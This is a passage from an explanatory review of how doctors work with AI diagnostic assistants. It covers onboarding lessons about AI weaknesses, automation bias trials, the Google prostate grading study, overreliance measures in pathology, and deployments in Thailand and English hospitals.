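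During onboarding, participants tried an example of each kind, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the general rule. With the AI's help, people who had these lessons scored 82.6%, compared with 77.2% for people who had not (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Another group, which practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method but never saw the rules, scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between the two trained groups is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points, so practice alone could account for much of the benefit.

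The lessons made no difference on a second task, answering multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5 (74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without).

Every participant in both experiments also read a card with basic facts about the AI, which Mozannar and colleagues based partly on the findings of *Hello AI*. The experiments therefore tested whether rules help beyond this information, not whether the information itself helps.

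In the 2021 case study, Cai and colleagues proposed building reminders into the software that doctors use every day, because so many pathologists had not mentioned the rule. The traffic-light experiment doesn't support the idea that constant reminders help. People who had the lessons and also saw the relevant rule beside the AI's answer scored 79.9%, slightly below those who had only the lessons, though the difference could be chance.

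Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed for the multiple-choice questions. They used two measures to decide whether a group of similar questions is worth a warning:

coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = the AI's errors in the group ÷ its correct answers in the group

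A rule with low coverage prevents few mistakes, and a rule with a low error ratio warns people away from an AI that is usually right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the AI gets at least one question in three wrong. GPT-3.5 had weaknesses that met this standard, but the algorithm from the earlier experiments was not good at finding them.

The usefulness of a rule also depends on the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such weaknesses, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If a company updates its grading assistant, doctors may have to unlearn an old rule and may not have an equally simple one to replace it.

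Stringham and colleagues also questioned judging the lessons by accuracy, because a person may realise that the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer. Teaching people the AI's weaknesses did help them predict whether it would be right. Not knowing the answer should be less of a problem in pathology, where doctors can usually grade a biopsy themselves, but it would remain a problem in the borderline cases where they most want help.

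### Training clinicians before they use AI

Health workers in another field wanted much the same information as the pathologists did. For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024; XAI means explainable AI), Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about a system that assesses the movements of stroke patients. Most could not say what accuracy score would be good enough. They wanted to know how the AI compared with therapists and what its practical benefits were, such as saving time. They also asked for a trial period, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them.

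Their answers also suggest that an explanation alone does not teach people much about how an AI will behave. After a tutorial on how the system worked, Lee and colleagues asked participants to predict three of its outputs for a new patient. Only three of the 16 participants got all three right. Together they made 29 correct predictions out of 48, or 60%. Each output had two possible values, so guessing would give about 50%.

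Some researchers now include the kind of practice these participants requested. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 mammogram readers watched a ten-minute video and then went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct answer. All the readers received this training, so the study cannot show how much difference it made.

Two recent trials in Pakistan trained all their participating doctors to use language models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the training itself. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through written cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, much higher than the 42.6% scored by those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher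 than the doctors who used it, so even after training they did not get the full benefit of its advice.

Training also did not protect doctors from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop on them would be about 28 points.

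There was no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. The course also covered language models in general, without specific guidance like that given to pathologists about grade groups 1 and 2. Neither trial can show whether such guidance would have worked better.

Doctors can benefit from AI without any onboarding. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with help from a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy improved although they had learned nothing about the AI beforehand. Students accepted its wrong advice most often, followed by the least experienced doctors. For a reasonably accurate system, onboarding may therefore matter less for improving average accuracy than for helping users, especially inexperienced ones, recognise the system's mistakes.

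Doctors also make the opposite mistake and ignore an AI that is right. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which this was the more common and more serious failure. The rule for grade groups 1 and 2 addressed this mistake by giving pathologists a reason to reconsider their own grade. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial needed a reason to reject the AI's answer instead. Training that makes doctors more sceptical of AI in general might help them reject wrong answers but also lead them to ignore more right ones, which is a good argument for telling them about particular kinds of case.

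## Testing whether pathologists decide better with AI

Once the onboarding materials were ready, Google's researchers could test whether the grading assistant helped. *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020) reports how the 20 general pathologists graded the 240 biopsies, each from a different patient. Carrie Cai and Michael Terry co-wrote the paper.

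### The 2020 grading study

The study was fully crossed, meaning every pathologist graded every biopsy both with and without the assistant. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. The researchers also split the pathologists into two groups, and if one group first graded a biopsy with the assistant, the other group first graded it without.

The same pathologists graded the same biopsies with and without the assistant, so differences in skill or case difficulty can't explain a difference in results. Pathologists may have remembered some biopsies the second time, but this would have helped their grading about equally in both conditions.

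The pathologists' agreement with the specialists rose from 69.7% to 75.3% with the assistant, a gain of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9). For biopsies in grade group 1, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. Pathologists also spent about 13% less time on each biopsy, agreed with one another more often and felt more confident.

The higher agreement shows only that the pathologists graded more like specialists. Steiner said in an interview in *AI Improves Accuracy of Prostate Cancer Grading* (2020) that it was still unknown whether grades given with the assistant better predict what happens to patients.

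It is also hard to say whether the pathologists did better with the assistant than the algorithm would have done alone. Google's *Using AI to identify the aggressiveness of prostate cancer* describes an earlier test on 498 tumour samples, in which the algorithm scored 72% and 19 general pathologists averaged 58%. The assisted pathologists scored 75%, but on a different set of samples. That set was probably easier, since unaided general pathologists scored 70% on it, and the algorithm would probably have scored higher on it too. A fair comparison needs the algorithm's score on the same 240 biopsies.

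The assistant was sometimes wrong. Steiner said that pathologists could often, but not always, ignore its errors, and he called for ways to reduce overreliance.

### How to count overreliance

You can't tell from an average gain how much pathologists overrelied on the assistant. A fully crossed study with 20 pathologists and 240 biopsies has 4,800 readings in each condition, so a gain of 5.6 percentage points is about 270 extra matches with the specialists. The assistant could have produced that gain by leading pathologists to correct 270 grades and introduce no new errors, or to correct 500 and introduce 230 new errors.

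To tell these apart, researchers need three answers for each case: the doctor's own, the AI's, and the doctor's final answer after seeing the AI's.

| Doctor's own answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The doctor corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The doctor ignored good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The doctor rejected bad advice |
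| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The AI failed to correct the doctor, and may have reassured them |

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) made this kind of count in an online experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which pathologists do routinely before genetic tests because a sample with too little tumour can give a false negative. They assessed 20 images alone, then the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI was a real model that was accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

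The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one.

The researchers then counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of 25%, which corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right one wrong 38 times. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error had fallen.

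Both results can be true. Suppose the correct figure is 22%, and an expert says 8% but then adopts the AI's estimate of 27%. Her error falls from 14 points to 5, but her answer is now on the wrong side of the line. Near misses like this cannot explain all 38 cases, though, because the average error in those cases was 23.6 points.

Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.) But the 560 estimates include some where the expert was already wrong or the AI was right, so the expert could not have abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. When experts were right and the AI was wrong, they therefore gave in to its advice more than 7% of the time.

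But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and some of those answers will cross the cutoff by chance. Everyone worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many reversals happen without it.

### How far the AI pulled their estimates

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how much weight the experts gave the AI. If *I* is an expert's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the final one, then

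*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

where *w* is the weight on the AI. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given it a weight of 0.5. Across all the estimates, a statistical model put the weight on the AI at 0.44 and the weight on the expert's own first estimate at 0.55.

Averaging two estimates is a good strategy if they are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, so a weight near one half is not overreliance in itself. People should still give the AI less weight when it is wrong. The experts did, but even poor advice pulled their estimates towards it.

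More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, which is another reason not to treat the higher confidence in Google's grading study as a benefit.

The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They abandoned right answers for wrong ones 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4). With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. The evidence is better that time pressure increased reliance on the AI overall. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*p* = 0.017).

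### When the AI makes the same mistake

Counting changed answers misses the case in the last row of the table, where the doctor and the AI are both wrong. The doctor then has no reason to change the answer and may become more certain of it. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this form of confirmation bias in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a paper for the 2025 CHI conference. Its task, images and 28 participants match those in *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the two papers appear to analyse the same experiment and should not count as independent evidence.

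Their main comparison used cases in which the expert was wrong both before and after seeing the AI's estimate. In 78 of these, the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the expert's first estimate. In another 139, the AI's estimate was further away.

| | AI close to the expert's first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
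| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have given the AI more weight when it supported their mistake. But when two estimates are nearly the same, it is hard to determine with a statistical model which one influenced the final answer. A simpler measure of reliance, calculated case by case, differed much less (0.55 against 0.49).

The difference in confidence is easier to understand. Agreement from a second reader is a good reason to feel more confident, as long as the two readers tend to make different mistakes. If they find the same images difficult, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule for grade groups 1 and 2 in Google's onboarding materials also depended on the two readers tending to make different mistakes.

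The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias and report that it weakened it. This conclusion is doubtful. It comes from a separate analysis of how far the final estimate stayed from the AI's, compared with how far apart the two had been at the start. The formula above can be rearranged to give

*F* − *A* = (1 − *w*)(*I* − *A*)

so an expert who always gives the AI the same weight will always stay the same fraction of the distance away, without any confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they added the comparison in the table, but they did not repeat that comparison for time pressure. The fraction fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. That is what one would expect if hurried experts simply relied on the AI more, as the other measure suggests they did.

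### An earlier lesson from clinics in Thailand

In all these experiments, the images were ready and no patient was waiting. Google Health had already learned how much such conditions can matter from a system that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses took the photographs and sent them to specialists elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to respond. The AI could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

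For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses often worked in rooms that were too bright for good photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and an accuracy test on good images would not have shown either problem.

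The system could still be accurate in these conditions. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients screened in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. But 31.5% of patients were referred, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease, so accuracy alone does not show how much work a screening system creates for the specialists who receive its referrals.

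### A prostate assistant in three English hospitals

The best evidence on how an AI grading assistant affects real prostate diagnoses comes from another company's product, Paige Prostate, which flags slides that may contain cancer and suggests a Gleason grade. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study of Paige Prostate at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. The study began in June 2022, lasted about two years and covered 1,613 cases. Specialist pathologists reported 1,049 of them with AI.

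The hospitals introduced the AI in stages. They first recorded their normal practice. After a short pilot, pathologists used the AI as a second reader, looking at its output only after completing and locking their own report. If the two disagreed in ways defined as important in the protocol, the pathologist ordered more tests or asked a colleague. In the last stage, pathologists could consult the AI from the start.

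As a second reader, the AI led to changes in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen changed the grade group. The other two changed a benign diagnosis, one to cancer and one to a suspicious but inconclusive finding. Local panels of specialists judged that five of the 21 changes (1.3% of all cases) could have affected treatment. For example, one patient's grade group rose from 2 to 3, so his doctors did not offer him active surveillance, and he had his prostate removed.

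Often, the AI mainly prompted a second look. In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade differed from both the AI's suggestion and the pathologist's first grade. In two of those 10, the AI suggested a higher grade, but the review ended with a lower one. A colleague's second opinion might have produced some of the same changes, but the study did not compare the two.

The protocol required these reviews in 142 of the 386 cases, and one hospital stopped this stage after 11 cases because the reviews and data entry took too long.

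None of the changes were between grade groups 1 and 2, where Google's assistant had seemed especially useful. This may be partly because the pathologists in Articulate Pro were specialists, while those in Google's study were generalists.

It is also uncertain how many of the changes were improvements. The hospitals could not wait for an expert panel to settle each diagnosis, and the colleague who gave the second opinion knew both the first pathologist's view and the AI's output. The AI may therefore have influenced the colleague's judgment of which was right.

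### The pathologist who knew a check was coming

In the case that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already seen a tiny suspicious spot. They thought it was probably benign but had considered ordering an extra stain to make sure. They expected the AI to flag the spot, so they locked the report as benign and waited. The AI flagged it, and the review ended in a diagnosis of grade group 1 cancer.

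The AI was recorded as catching a cancer that the pathologist had missed, but the pathologist said they would have ordered the stain even without the AI. People who expect their first answer to be checked may take less care over it, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

Knowing that an AI will check their work may also make pathologists more careful. At one hospital, they called 9.2% of cases suspicious but inconclusive during the second-reader stage, compared with 6.0% before the AI was introduced and 3.9% in the last stage. Browning and colleagues suggest that this could be chance, or that pathologists looked harder because they did not want the AI to find something they had missed. An answer given just before an AI check may differ from what the doctor would have written without one. Google's crossed design avoids this problem because no AI check followed the unaided readings.

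### Faster reports and fewer extra stains

Browning and colleagues measured the effect on workload by comparing the last stage with normal practice before the AI. The extra stains are immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to help tell cancer from benign tissue.

| Hospital | Mean turnaround before AI | Mean turnaround with AI | Adjusted change | Cases with extra stains before AI | Cases with extra stains with AI |
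|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 163.4 hours | 130.6 hours | −30.1 hours (*p* < 0.0001) | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| B | 134.4 hours | 140.1 hours | +6.4 hours (*p* = 0.4) | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| C | 302.7 hours | 274.3 hours | −28.9 hours (*p* = 0.08) | 40.0% | 20.7% |

The reduction in staining is the more convincing result, because it was large and statistically significant at all three hospitals. Turnaround clearly improved only at hospital A, which had built the AI into its existing software. At hospital B, a second pathologist checked every case before a scheduled meeting, so the meeting largely determined when the report was finished.

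The pathologists had not noticed the change in staining. In a survey at the end of the study, only one of eight agreed that the AI might reduce requests for extra stains. As with the trust ratings for SMILY, asking doctors about a system can't replace measuring how they use it.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the AI caused these changes, because staff, habits and workloads can all shift over two years. At hospital C, only two of the four pathologists in the last stage had taken part in the first. Browning and colleagues report no major changes to laboratory processes and adjusted for the mix of diagnoses, but randomly assigning cases to AI or normal practice would have been a stronger test. Some of the authors were employees of Paige, which helped design the study and prepare the paper but took no part in analysing or interpreting the data.

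Browning and colleagues estimate that using the AI across the UK could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 patients a year, shorten waits and avoid tens of thousands of staining requests. The estimate combines benefits from two different ways of using the AI. The changed diagnoses came from the second-reader stage, which required time-consuming reviews, while the savings came from the last stage, which did not. A hospital that adopts the AI to save time may not get the same corrections.

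The last stage also made overreliance very hard to detect, because pathologists no longer recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers judged the AI's accuracy against the final report, which the AI might have influenced. If the AI missed a cancer and the pathologist trusted it, the case would count as a correct negative.

The figures from hospitals A and B don't rule this out. In the second-reader stage, the final report was cancer or suspicious in 11 of the 54 cases where the AI flagged nothing. In the last stage, this happened in only two of 90 such cases. The numbers are small, and pathologists may have been unusually cautious in the earlier stage. But pathologists may also have accepted the AI's negative results more readily once they could see them from the start. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function, so overreliance would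 be most dangerous there. An independent pathologist could check for overreliance by rereading the unflagged cases without seeing the AI's output or the original report.
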